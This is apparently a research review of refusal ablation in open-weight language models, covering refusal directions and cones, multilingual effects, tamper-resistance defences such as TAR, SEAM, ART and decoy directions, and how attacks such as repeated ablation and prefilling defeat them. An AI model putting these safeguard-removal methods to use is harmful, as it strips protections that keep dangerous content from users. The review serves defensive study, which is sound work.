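The judges also add an uncertain amount to the differences between studies. Young compared WildGuard with a search for stock refusal phrases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.73 on unedited models and 0.40 on ablated ones, whose long answers often contain disclaimers. A judge that works well on unedited models may therefore be less reliable on ablated ones. Language makes this problem worse. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, compared two automatic refusal detectors using F1, a score out of 100 that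 penalises both missed refusals and false alarms. The detector trained on African languages scored over 90, while an existing multilingual one scored below 70. A gap that large between judges could easily produce a ten-point difference between studies.

Published edits are not generally cruder than laboratory ones. Young compared eight ablated models published by other people with versions made for the study, and four of the eight refused less than Young's best version of the same model. On knowledge and coding tests, those four scored within a point of either Young's best version or the original model. Publishers can spend as long as they like on an edit, whereas researchers who want a fair comparison have to decide in advance how much effort to spend and which side effects to allow.

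The effect of an edit also depends partly on chance. When Young repeated the same automated edits on two small models with a different random seed, refusal changed by a median of 9 points and in one case by 25. Pardo tested one edited copy of each size. The publisher's recipe may give more consistent results than the ones Young used, but with only one copy of each size, we can't tell how much of the 25-point difference between E2B and E4B comes from the models and how much from the particular edits.

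Gemma 4 may be harder to ablate along one direction. Of the three main direction-based edits in Young's experiments, the simplest left the 31B model refusing as often as before, and the most successful left it refusing 40% of harmful prompts. Adjusting the most successful edit for a feature of Gemma's architecture cut refusals to about 20%, but the model's average score on capability tests fell by 21 points. Pardo's 64% compliance is consistent with these results. Gemma's resistance is little reassurance, because another kind of edit in Young's study brought refusal below 1%.

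Evidence on the same publisher's other models is too limited to settle the matter. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) includes a check of a Qwen model and the Gemma 4 model that Pardo left out, using six sensitive prompts in Polish and English. The ablated versions refused at most one prompt in six (0–17%). The removal of refusal looks much more complete than in Pardo's results, but a model that refuses a third of all harmful prompts would refuse at most one of six prompts about 35% of the time.

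The same study found a fault that could distort other tests of downloaded models. One ablated copy came with a different chat template, the file that arranges the user's text and the developer's instructions before the model reads them. In a first run, the template wrapped the developer's instructions in stray brackets and formatting codes, so the test was partly measuring a formatting error. The researchers found the fault by comparing the exact input each model received. Pardo describes no such comparison, although the fault would matter less in a test that gives the model only a user's question.

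Pardo proposes making a second set of edits to the same Gemma 4 models with the procedure that Wang and colleagues used. If compliance again stopped at around 70% under the same judge, the cause would be Gemma 4 or the way Pardo counts compliance. If it reached 90%, the cause would be the published recipe.

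## Whether refusal is one direction or several

After ablation, the two larger Gemma 4 models in Pardo's test still failed to comply fully with about a third of harmful prompts. One possible explanation is that refusal depends on more than the direction that such edits remove. The 2024 paper's title says that a single direction mediates refusal, which could mean at least three things:

- Removing one direction is enough to stop most refusals.
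- One direction contains everything the model uses to refuse.
- Removing that direction also removes the model's knowledge that a request is harmful.

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction is enough to suppress refusal in the models they tested. A model altered this way could still have other means of refusing, and it could still recognise harm.

### A toy model with two reasons to refuse

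Suppose a model's activations have three entries. The first signals refusal on safety grounds, and the second signals refusal because the model can't do the task. The third indicates that the request is harmful, but affects only whether the model adds a warning. The model refuses whenever the first or second entry exceeds 4. Ablating the direction (1, 0, 0) sets the first entry to zero.

| Request | Activation | Refused? | After ablation | Refused? |
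|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 1, 0) | No | (0, 1, 0) | No |
| Harmful | (5, 3, 5) | Yes | (0, 3, 5) | No |
| Beyond the model's abilities | (1, 5, 0) | Yes | (0, 5, 0) | Yes |
| Harmful and beyond its abilities | (5, 5, 5) | Yes | (0, 5, 5) | Yes |

Removing one direction is enough to make the model answer the harmful requests it can fulfil. But that direction doesn't contain everything the model uses to refuse, because the second entry still triggers refusals. The model also still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, since the third entry hasn't changed.

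Causing a refusal is easier than preventing one in this model, because adding 4 to either of the first two entries makes it refuse the ordinary request, while an edit that stops every refusal has to act on both entries.

### Knowledge of harm after ablation

Real models also seem to keep much of their moral knowledge after ablation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes tests on chat models from three families, in which newly trained classifiers could still identify moral content from the activations with perfect accuracy after ablation. In OLMo-3, ablation cut refusal of borderline and harmful requests from 25% to zero, while the model's score on 48 forced-choice moral scenarios fell from 0.75 to 0.73, a difference of about one scenario.

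These tests could miss a partial loss, because a classifier can still be right every time after the information it relies on has weakened. Recognising moral content is also not quite the same as recognising that a particular request is harmful. Khindkar and Povarova (2026) give more direct evidence in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, though only from a few examples. When they suppressed harm-related components late in Gemma 2 9B, some replies changed from "I cannot provide" to warnings that the request was dangerous. The model could hardly have written those warnings without recognising the harm.

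Unedited models often recognise harm in low-resource languages without refusing, so recognising harm does not guarantee refusal. If ablation leaves recognition intact, that would help explain why the ablated Llama models relearned to refuse so readily.

### Searching for other directions

Wollschläger and colleagues asked whether the difference of averages is the only direction that controls refusal. They kept the model's weights fixed, started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step towards three goals. Ablating the vector should make the model answer harmful prompts, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should leave its answers to harmless prompts unchanged.

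The resulting directions removed refusal about as well as the difference of averages did, with fewer side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, the TruthfulQA score fell by 4.4 points instead of 8.3, and across seven models the loss was 40% smaller on average. A good part of the damage to TruthfulQA seems to come from impurities in the usual estimate of the direction rather than from the loss of refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal, which they call cones. An N-dimensional cone has N perpendicular edges, b₁ to b_N, each of length one, and contains every direction of the form

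r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

where no weight λ is negative and at least one is positive. In two dimensions, this is the quarter-plane between two perpendicular arrows. To count as a refusal cone, every direction inside it has to work, both when added and when ablated. The team therefore optimised the edges together with random directions from between them, and made the edges perpendicular again after every step.

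They found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. To check a cone, they drew 256 directions from it and ablated each one separately. As the number of dimensions grew, more of these directions worked badly. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, perhaps because their activations have more entries. In the smallest Gemma model, performance dropped considerably beyond four dimensions.

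### A cone can surround a single direction

Finding a cone doesn't prove that a model has several mechanisms for refusing. Suppose the toy model now adds its first two entries and refuses when the total exceeds 6. The harmful request (5, 3, 5) has a total of 8. Removing the first entry lowers the total to 3, and removing the second lowers it to 5, so removing either of these two perpendicular directions stops the refusal. Removing any mixture of them with positive weights does too.

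Yet this model's decision depends on only one number, the total of the first two entries. Removing the direction midway between those entries, (0.71, 0.71, 0), turns the activation into (1, −1, 5) and brings the total to zero. The directions on either side work because they partly overlap with this one. The example also shows why the weights in a cone can't be negative. Removing (0.71, −0.71, 0), which has a negative weight on the second entry, gives (4, 4, 5). The total is still 8, so the model still refuses.

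The same thing could happen in five dimensions. If a cone has five perpendicular edges, the direction equally close to all of them has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each. All five edges could then work through their overlap with that one central direction. Each would overlap with it less than in a smaller cone, which would fit the finding that larger cones contain more directions that work badly. Showing that refusal has separate mechanisms therefore takes further evidence.

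### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

If directions r and v are perpendicular, ablating r leaves the component along v unchanged at that point in the network:

v·x' = v·x − (v·r)(r·x) = v·x

The next layer, however, computes its contribution from the edited activation. Suppose the next layer of the toy model adds half of the first entry to the second. For the harmful request, this would normally raise the second entry from 3 to 5.5, but if an edit has removed the first entry, the second entry stays at 3. The edit has therefore also weakened a signal perpendicular to the direction it removed.

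Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in real models. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of averages. They then ablated each direction in turn and measured how strongly the other appeared in the activations on 128 harmful prompts. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence, which two directions pass if ablating one doesn't change the other's cosine with the activations at any layer. With this condition added, the search still found several directions that removed refusals much better than random vectors did. Each new direction also had to be independent of all the earlier ones, and later directions were less effective, either because the search became harder or because few independent directions remained.

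In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions steadily raised the attack success rate. With four or more, it exceeded the rate for the difference of averages, although each further direction added less. Combining differences of averages from different layers gave no such improvement. The team also found that text alone could suppress one of the independent directions. They used an automated search to find strings that weakened it when appended to harmful prompts, and these strings got past the model's refusals 36% of the time. Prompts can therefore affect this direction, so its effect on refusal is not merely an artifact of editing the model.

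This is better evidence for separate mechanisms than the cones are, but the search enforced independence only at the end of the prompt and only under ablation. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained every direction on the same example answers, which they had generated using the difference of averages. They acknowledge that this may have kept the search from finding mechanisms that differ more.

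### How many directions an attacker needs

Even if several directions control refusal, an attacker may need to remove only one. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, removed one, two, three or five directions at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Removing one was enough to suppress refusal of harmful requests, and removing more brought little improvement. In Qwen, removing three or more made the text less coherent. The team extracted directions by three statistical methods. All three worked in Qwen and two worked in Llama, so there was more than one effective choice of direction.

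This doesn't contradict Wollschläger and colleagues, because a model can have several directions that each give adequate control over refusal. The extra directions matter to an attacker mainly when the usual direction fails. Young's comparison of older and newer releases gives no clear sign that that direction fails more often on recent models in general.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Most of these experiments are about refusals of harmful requests, but models also refuse for other reasons. Joad and colleagues compared eleven kinds of refusal. Six involve safety or content policy, two involve requests that exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person, two involve questions that are incomplete or have no definite answer, and one comes from a test of over-refusal.

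The cosines between these directions were typically only 0.4 to 0.6, but directions for refusals on similar grounds were much more alike, as a selection of results from Gemma 2 9B shows.

| | Crime | Hate speech | Professional advice | Beyond abilities | Incomplete question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Professional advice | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
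| Beyond abilities | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Incomplete question | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Sampling noise can't explain the low values. When the team computed the same category's direction from different samples of prompts, the cosines averaged 0.97 to 0.99. Subject matter probably isn't the whole explanation either, because each category covered many topics and most topics appeared in several categories.

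Adding any of the eleven directions still produced nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. At a moderate strength, the crime direction made Gemma refuse 98% of the prompts it should refuse and 66% of the harmless ones. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person had to be added at a greater strength to reach similar rates, 100% and 66%. Half of the harmless test prompts were ones Gemma had already wrongly refused, so these over-refusal rates are higher than they would be on everyday requests.

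The stated reason for refusing did change. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals in a sample of harmful prompts cited its limitations as an AI. With the crime direction, 88% cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3 8B, where the first direction also most often produced safety refusals.

### What ablation leaves behind

Removing a direction computed from safety refusals did not stop every other kind of refusal. Gemma then refused at most 15% of the test prompts in any category related to safety or over-refusal, but 34% to 45% in the four categories about abilities and unclear questions. This matches the first toy model, where ablation leaves the second entry free to trigger refusals. Refusals about abilities and unclear questions also do little to prevent misuse, since a reply like "I can't see the picture you mention" withholds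 nothing harmful.

Khindkar and Povarova reduced Gemma 2 9B's refusal of harmful requests separately from its refusal of questions about itself, such as what its hidden instructions say. The two corresponding directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25. Suppressing components tied to harm cut refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusal of questions about the model at 100%. Suppressing components tied to self-reference cut refusal of those questions from 100% to 35% and refusal of harmful requests only to 95%. However, many of the self-reference refusals became evasive answers that revealed no more than before, and each test used only 10 to 20 prompts.

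The ablation results from Joad and colleagues are harder to interpret because they depend heavily on the prompts used to compute each direction. Of two directions computed from the same safety dataset, one removed 1.8% of Gemma's refusals and the other removed 75.8%. The 81% reported earlier for a direction computed from all eleven categories was the best of five attempts with carefully filtered prompts. Those attempts averaged 79%, but unfiltered mixtures of the same categories averaged less than 50%. In Qwen 7B, five unfiltered mixtures of the same size removed between 17% and 64% of refusals. When a direction computed from one category fails to remove refusals in others, it may therefore just be a poor estimate of a direction the categories share, so the failure is weak evidence that each category has its own mechanism.

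### Matching the prompts

Differences between prompts can also make kinds of refusal look more distinct than they are. To control for this, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four questions, keeping the topic and form the same within each set. One question asks for something the model can't know, such as a fact about an invented person, and another asks for something it shouldn't reveal. The other two are answerable versions of those questions.

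The cosine between the directions for the two kinds of refusal peaked at 0.70 to 0.79 in the six models tested. In Joad and colleagues' data, the cosine between the directions for general safety refusals and for requests beyond the model's abilities was 0.69 when both sets of prompts came from one dataset and 0.30 when they came from different ones. This gap suggests that differences between datasets account for some of the apparent variety in refusal directions.

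Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between them, and describe this as a large common part. The figure adds nothing to the cosine, because it follows directly from it. For two directions of length one with cosine c, the component is

√((1 + c)/2)

which is 0.94 when c is 0.75. Even perpendicular directions would have a component of 0.71, so 0.94 is less impressive than it sounds.

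They also tested whether a classifier trained to detect one kind of refusal from activations could detect the other, which is more informative. The classifier trained on safety refusals was right about refusals due to missing knowledge 80% to 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The one trained on missing knowledge was right about safety refusals only 58% to 63% of the time. The safety direction seems to capture more of what the two kinds of refusal share.

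Refusals that follow an explicit instruction may differ more. When Wang, Miehling and colleagues told models to decline every request, removing the safety directions did little to stop the refusals. Removing directions computed from examples of instructed refusal didn't work either, even five at once. Llama kept refusing, and Qwen's text deteriorated. The team may not have found the right directions, so this doesn't prove that instructed refusal needs more than five. They also computed these directions from finished replies but the safety directions from prompts, so the comparison varies both the method and the kind of refusal.

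### The shared core

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for what the eleven directions have in common. A sparse autoencoder breaks each activation down into a few components from a large dictionary. Researchers try to infer what a component represents from the prompts that activate it. For example, one component may respond to requests for malware and another to questions about missing attachments.

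For each of the eleven kinds of refusal, the team ranked 16,384 components by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. At each of three depths in Gemma, between 878 and 893 components were on all eleven lists. The rest were on only some lists and included components tied to particular topics or styles of refusal. On this account, the eleven directions are different mixtures of largely the same components, which is why adding any of the directions causes refusal.

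The overlap probably exaggerates how much the categories share. Khindkar and Povarova, who used the same kind of dictionary, report that only about 90 components are active on a typical prompt. Many entries low on a list of 1,000 may therefore hardly distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, and could appear on every list for reasons unrelated to refusal. Most of the categories also shared the same pool of harmless prompts, which could add to the overlap. The steering results make a shared core likely, but it may be much smaller than 880 components.

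### What this means for other languages

If refusals in other languages also depend on the shared core, that would explain why removing a direction computed from English prompts weakens them too. The directions computed from each language could then be far from parallel, as in Pardo's test, and the edit would still affect refusal in every language.

Leftover components would explain why removing one direction sometimes leaves some refusals in other languages. In the PolyRefuse experiments, Gemma still refused 13% of harmful Yoruba prompts after the English direction was removed. Some of those refusals may have been unrelated to safety. Aziz and colleagues found that the same model refused about 10% of harmless prompts in low-resource languages, and Faruna's manual check found that many apparent refusals in smaller models were really expressions of uncertainty about the language. Such refusals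 are the most likely to remain after a safety direction is removed. If they make up most of the remaining Yoruba refusals, the 70% figure understates how completely removing the English direction eliminates safety refusals in Yoruba.

No published study seems to have tested this directly by comparing different kinds of refusal across several languages and then removing their directions. In the nearest work, Ifebi and colleagues trained classifiers for separate categories of harm in each language, but these measure whether a model detects harm, not which refusals remain after a direction is removed.

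Such an experiment could start by removing an English safety direction and sorting the remaining refusals in each language by the reason the model gives. If the leftover components correspond to kinds of refusal, safety refusals should disappear in every language, while replies about missing information or abilities remain. If they correspond to languages, safety refusals should survive in only some languages. Translated prompts would suffice for a first attempt, but Ivanova points out that what a model should refuse can vary with culture and law, so a fuller version would need requests written separately for each language.

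## Safeguards against fine-tuning, tested against ablation

Much of the work on protecting open-weight models has focused on attackers who fine-tune them, but an attacker who can ablate a model doesn't need to train it. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two prominent fine-tuning safeguards, TAR and SEAM, against ablation.

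### Two ways to resist further training

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, rehearses fine-tuning attacks during training. At each step it fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful examples, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will achieve less. If θ stands for the model's weights, training minimises

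λ₁·H(attack(θ)) + λ₂·U(θ)

H is the harmfulness of the attacked copy, U is the usefulness the original has lost, and the two λs weight these terms. Ordinary safety training reduces the harmfulness of θ itself, before any attack.

TAR was better at suppressing hazardous knowledge than at preserving refusal. After fine-tuning attacks, Llama 3 8B with TAR answered 35% of a set of biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 71% without a safeguard and 25% for guessing. When Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to preserve refusals, fine-tuning attacks still succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model, and the model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

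Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), a different team from the one that built PolyRefuse, described SEAM in *Self-Destructive Language Models*. SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model. Fine-tuning works by computing a gradient, the direction in which a change to the weights would increase the model's error fastest, and then moving the weights a small step the opposite way. Let a be the gradient for harmful examples and b the gradient for ordinary tasks. A step of size η against a changes the error on ordinary tasks by approximately

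−η(a·b)

SEAM trains the model until a and b point in opposing directions, which makes a·b negative and the change in error on ordinary tasks positive. For example, if a = (1, 0), b = (−0.6, 0.8) and η = 0.1, the step lowers the error on harmful examples by 0.1 and raises the error on ordinary tasks by 0.06. SEAM also trains the model away from harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model.

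In one test on Llama 2 7B, the team built the safeguard using seven categories of harm and attacked it with examples from the others. The strongest attack gave the unprotected model a harmfulness score of 77.5% and left its general abilities nearly intact. The protected model scored zero for harmfulness, and its average on general tests fell from about 51% to 27%, making it useless to the attacker.

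Kuo and colleagues argue that both safeguards rest on an implicit assumption that the model has to learn its harmful behaviour from the attacker. Neither original paper states this assumption, but in both the attacker can change the weights only by training them. Much of the harmful knowledge is already in the model from pretraining, and ablation exposes it without gradient-based training. Ablation is therefore not among the attacks that TAR simulates, and it does not trigger the damage that SEAM is designed to cause.

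### What ablation did to them

Kuo and colleagues retrained both safeguards on Llama 3.1 8B and tried 96 variants of a permanent ablation on each model, varying its strength and the part of the network it changed. A judge model then classified each reply as harmful or not. The table gives attack success rates before and after ablation on BeaverTails and two other collections of harmful requests.

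| Safeguard | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary safety training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM made the model safer before the attack and hardly safer after it. TAR did much better on BeaverTails, but its AdvBench result shows that this protection depends on the prompts. Its HarmBench result is probably wrong. Another table in the paper gives 77% for the same test, and five randomly chosen variants already reached 52%, so all 96 together can't have reached only 33%. (That table also gives 68% for AdvBench.)

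TAR's 26% on BeaverTails looks fragile too. On Gemma 3 1B, ablation succeeded against TAR 76% of the time. In a later experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with a different judge, the rate on BeaverTails was 83%. TAR also makes the model much less capable. It scored 47.4% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model, so some harmful answers may be missing only because the model has become worse at answering. Ablation itself changed the three models' MMLU scores by at most 1.5 points.

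The version of SEAM in these experiments may have been weak. When Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned it on data that was one tenth harmful, the attack succeeded 73.4% of the time, almost as often as on the ordinary model (76.6%). In the original SEAM experiments, the harmfulness score stayed below 10% even when a fifth of the data was harmful. Kuo and colleagues trained SEAM on a different dataset, which might explain the gap. A better-trained version could do somewhat better against ablation, but its main mechanism still wouldn't help, because it responds to fine-tuning and ablation doesn't involve any.

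### Ninety-six attempts at each prompt

Kuo and colleagues counted a prompt as broken if any of the 96 variants produced a harmful answer. This criterion fits a determined attacker, who needs only one harmful answer and can run every variant on private hardware, then use an automatic judge to find the successes.

This measure overstates what a single edited model would do, and most people download only one. Kuo and colleagues therefore also measured smaller numbers of variants, chosen either at random or for having worked best on a separate set of prompts.

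| Safeguard and test | One random variant | One pre-selected variant | Ten pre-selected variants | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, BeaverTails | 4% | 58% | 70% | 73% |
| SEAM, AdvBench | 4% | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| TAR, BeaverTails | 5% | 6% | 15% | 26% |
| TAR, AdvBench | 13% | 30% | 52% | 68% |

Against SEAM, one well-chosen edit accounted for most of the attack's effect. Against TAR on BeaverTails, the best single edit reached 6%, compared with 5% for the unedited model. Nearly all of the rise to 26% came from making more attempts.

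More attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If it mislabelled just 0.3% of harmless replies, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 96 replies would be

1 − 0.997⁹⁶ ≈ 0.25

That is almost all of TAR's 26%. Real errors would tend to fall on the same prompts, so the true effect is probably smaller. A fairer baseline would be to give the unedited model 96 attempts as well, or to remove 96 random directions, but Kuo and colleagues report neither. The AdvBench figures are more convincing because a single pre-selected edit raised TAR's rate from 4% to 30%.

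The attacker can also combine methods. Prefilling, which supplies the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue, had little effect on the 8-billion-parameter models. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama with SEAM, however, ablation succeeded 41% of the time alone and 80% of the time with prefilling.

### Rehearsing the ablation itself

Kuo and colleagues propose a defence that applies TAR's idea of rehearsal to ablation. Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) computes a refusal direction at each layer, simulates removing each one, and keeps the removal that makes harmful answers most likely. It then computes the weight change that would make those answers less likely in the ablated copy, and applies that change to the original model. It also trains the original on refusals in the usual way. The aim is a model that still withholds harmful answers after someone removes the refusal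 direction.

The table shows how often ablation succeeded on BeaverTails with and without ART, and how often the Gemma model refused harmless instructions.

| Existing safeguard | Gemma 3 1B, ablated | Llama 3.1 8B, ablated | Harmless requests refused (Gemma, before ablation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% → 49% with ART | 99% → 65% with ART | 0% → 11% with ART |
| SEAM | 80% → 64% with ART | 98% → 78% with ART | 3% → 9% with ART |
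| TAR | 76% → 55% with ART | 83% → 67% with ART | 13.5% → 5% with ART |

ART helped in every case, but ablation still succeeded on about half of the prompts or more. Adding prefilling raised the success rate against Gemma with ART alone from 49% to 67%. ART alone gave no protection against fine-tuning, which succeeded on Llama 76.8% of the time. Combining ART with TAR lowered that rate to 43.0% but required two rounds of defensive training.

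Refusing one harmless request in nine would annoy most users. The other measure of usefulness, the overlap between the model's answers and reference answers, barely changed, and ART lowered over-refusal in the TAR model. Kuo and colleagues trained for only a short time (200 steps for Gemma), so a longer run might protect the model better or make it less useful. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, have since compared ART with six other defences, including their own, which ranked first.

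### Withholding an answer and not knowing it

TAR trains models to resist fine-tuning and ART trains them to resist ablation, but each offers little protection against the other attack. Casper and colleagues see this as a general weakness of tamper-resistant training, which has so far covered only a narrow class of attacks at a time. A defender who relies on refusal has to anticipate every way of disabling it, because the model still contains the information it refuses to give.

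*Willing but Unable* (2026), a study of models that write code, illustrates how much ability a model that refuses can still have. It reports that a 14-billion-parameter model refused the test requests and produced no code. After ablation, the model refused none of them, and at least 95% of its programs had valid syntax. Ablation adds no ability, so it can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

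Developers can try to keep such facts out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood.

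The team didn't test ablation. Their models had no chat training, so they had no trained refusals to remove. The nearest test was an attack that altered the models' activations to draw out the missing knowledge. The attack failed when a model had to score each possible answer separately, but worked surprisingly well when the model saw all the choices together, perhaps because it trained the model to guess from how the choices were written.

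The difficulty of restoring filtered knowledge depends mostly on whether the attacker has the data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing, given a suitable dataset. In their own experiments, on models trained on protein sequences instead of text, restoring the largest model's lost knowledge of viruses cost at most about $80. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the bottleneck, and note that the dataset and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering therefore gives some protection against an amateur with a graphics card, but little against a laboratory that already has the data. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance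 in Open-Weight Models*, doubt that missing information explains the resistance at all, because they largely closed the gap in short fine-tuning attacks by rescaling some weights in a way that didn't change the model's answers.

Newer methods make an attacker's work harder still, at least in small models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered, the equivalent fraction was about one thirtieth. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones, so a developer can use filtering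 and refusal together.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) periodically trained the model to get worse at medical text during pretraining, in addition to filtering the data. At a billion parameters, the model needed 20 times as much fine-tuning to match an unfiltered one as it did after filtering alone, but that was still only 2.1 million tokens, roughly the length of twenty novels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another approach, which confines unwanted knowledge to parameters that the developer can delete. When some of the training documents were mislabeled, this approach removed the knowledge with less damage to other abilities than filtering did.

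Filtering has limits that more computing power won't fix. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. An added safeguard resisted this, but no combination they tried withstood fine-tuning together with dangerous information in the prompt. Filtering also seems to work only for harmful behaviour that requires specialised knowledge. A model can write a threatening message without such knowledge, and many of the requests in BeaverTails are of this kind, so an open-weight model still depends on refusal to block them.

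### Beyond English

Kuo and colleagues tested only in English. An English-derived edit that defeats SEAM would probably also weaken its refusals in other safety-aligned languages, because such edits did so in ordinary chat models in the PolyRefuse experiments and nothing in SEAM's design separates one language from another. But an edit with a 73% success rate in English could have a much higher or lower rate in another language, such as Korean.

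It is harder to predict whether the partial resistance of TAR and ART extends to other languages. If training on English examples changed a signal that the languages share, it may protect all of them. But if it mainly changed how the model handles English text, ablation may work in Arabic or Thai almost as well as before. An attacker could also compute the refusal direction from German prompts, which worked about as well as English ones on unprotected models and which ART did not use in training.

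Filtering training data is also difficult, according to O'Brien and colleagues, partly because web text is in many languages. The first stage of their filter looks for particular terms. A list of English terms would miss the same facts written in Russian, and a model that learned them in Russian could probably state them in English.

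## Defences that target the refusal direction

Ablation succeeds when an attacker can measure the refusal direction and the model's refusals depend on it. A defender can train refusals that survive the direction's removal, keep the attacker from measuring it accurately, or let the attack remove refusals but make the model's answers useless. By late 2026 researchers had tried all three defences, almost entirely in English.

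### Refusals trained to survive

The refusal signal is strongest near the end of the prompt, where attackers usually measure it. Extended refusal, a fine-tuning method from 2025, spreads refusal over many more positions in the text, so a single measurement should capture less of it. DeepRefusal, from the same year, removes refusal directions during fine-tuning while training the model to refuse, so the model has to learn to refuse without them.

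The evidence for both methods is narrow. According to a survey by Brugere and colleagues, extended refusal was tested on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, against one ablation attack, and was not compared with any competing defence. The tests of DeepRefusal covered four models and added three attacks that do not change the weights, but they also included only one form of ablation. A defence can pass such a test and still fail when the attacker measures the direction elsewhere in the model or with other prompts.

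That difference was large for ReFAT, a close relative of DeepRefusal. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) tested ReFAT on Llama 3 8B. Standard ablation succeeded 85.1% of the time on the unprotected model and 4.4% with ReFAT. But the best of 200 edits tried by an automated search succeeded 85.3% of the time with ReFAT, compared with 88.7% on the unprotected model. ReFAT also made the model overcautious. The model fully answered 60.4% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, down from 94.8% without ReFAT.

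### Planting a false direction

Muhamed and colleagues' own defence leaves the refusal mechanism in place and misleads the attacker's measurement. They take over a few neurons (individual computing units) that contribute little to the model's output. Each one measures how far an activation extends along the refusal direction and responds by adding a large push in a perpendicular direction, the decoy. If a is the extent along the refusal direction, the size of the push is proportional to

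a²·σ(βa)

where β is a positive constant and σ rises smoothly from 0 for very negative inputs to 1 for very positive ones. Harmful prompts therefore trigger a strong push and harmless ones a weak one, so the decoy dominates the difference between their averages.

Suppose that, late in the network, activations for harmful prompts lie 3 units further along the refusal direction than those for harmless prompts, and 30 units further along the decoy direction. The attacker measures a difference of (3, 30). Scaled to length one, this is about (0.10, 0.995), so its cosine with the refusal direction is only 0.10.

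Removing the whole difference should still make the two averages identical, as in ordinary ablation. It doesn't here, because the decoys come early in the network and the edit strips out their push immediately. By the time a later layer adds the real refusal signal, the activations of the two groups differ by (3, 0) and no longer by (3, 30). Ablation then gives

(3, 0) − 0.30 × (0.10, 0.995) ≈ (2.97, −0.30)

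which leaves 99% of the refusal signal in place. Real networks are messier, but the position of the decoys does matter. In one test on Qwen3 8B, ablation succeeded 80% of the time when the decoys were among the layers that produce refusal, and 35% when they came before them.

The defence kept the success rate of standard ablation below 10% in six model families when its settings were tuned for each model. On Llama 3 8B, standard ablation succeeded 1.8% of the time, and the best of 200 edits tried by an automated search succeeded 18% of the time. One optimisation run takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the defences that require fine-tuning. A company that hosts other people's models could therefore apply it to many of them.

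The toy calculation shows how to defeat the defence. After removing the decoy, the attacker can measure again, and the remaining difference of (2.97, −0.30) points almost exactly along the refusal direction. Muhamed and colleagues tested this attack over eight rounds, keeping all earlier removals in place. They used a version of their defence with eight varied decoys per layer, so that one removal would not remove them all. The figures are attack success rates on Llama 3 8B.

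| Defence | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Highest in eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 47% | 63% | 73% |
| Decoys | 0% | 28% | 65% | 65% |
| RepBend | 4% | 21% | 43% | 58% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 75% | 69% | 75% |
| ReFAT | 3% | 1% | 5% | 60% |

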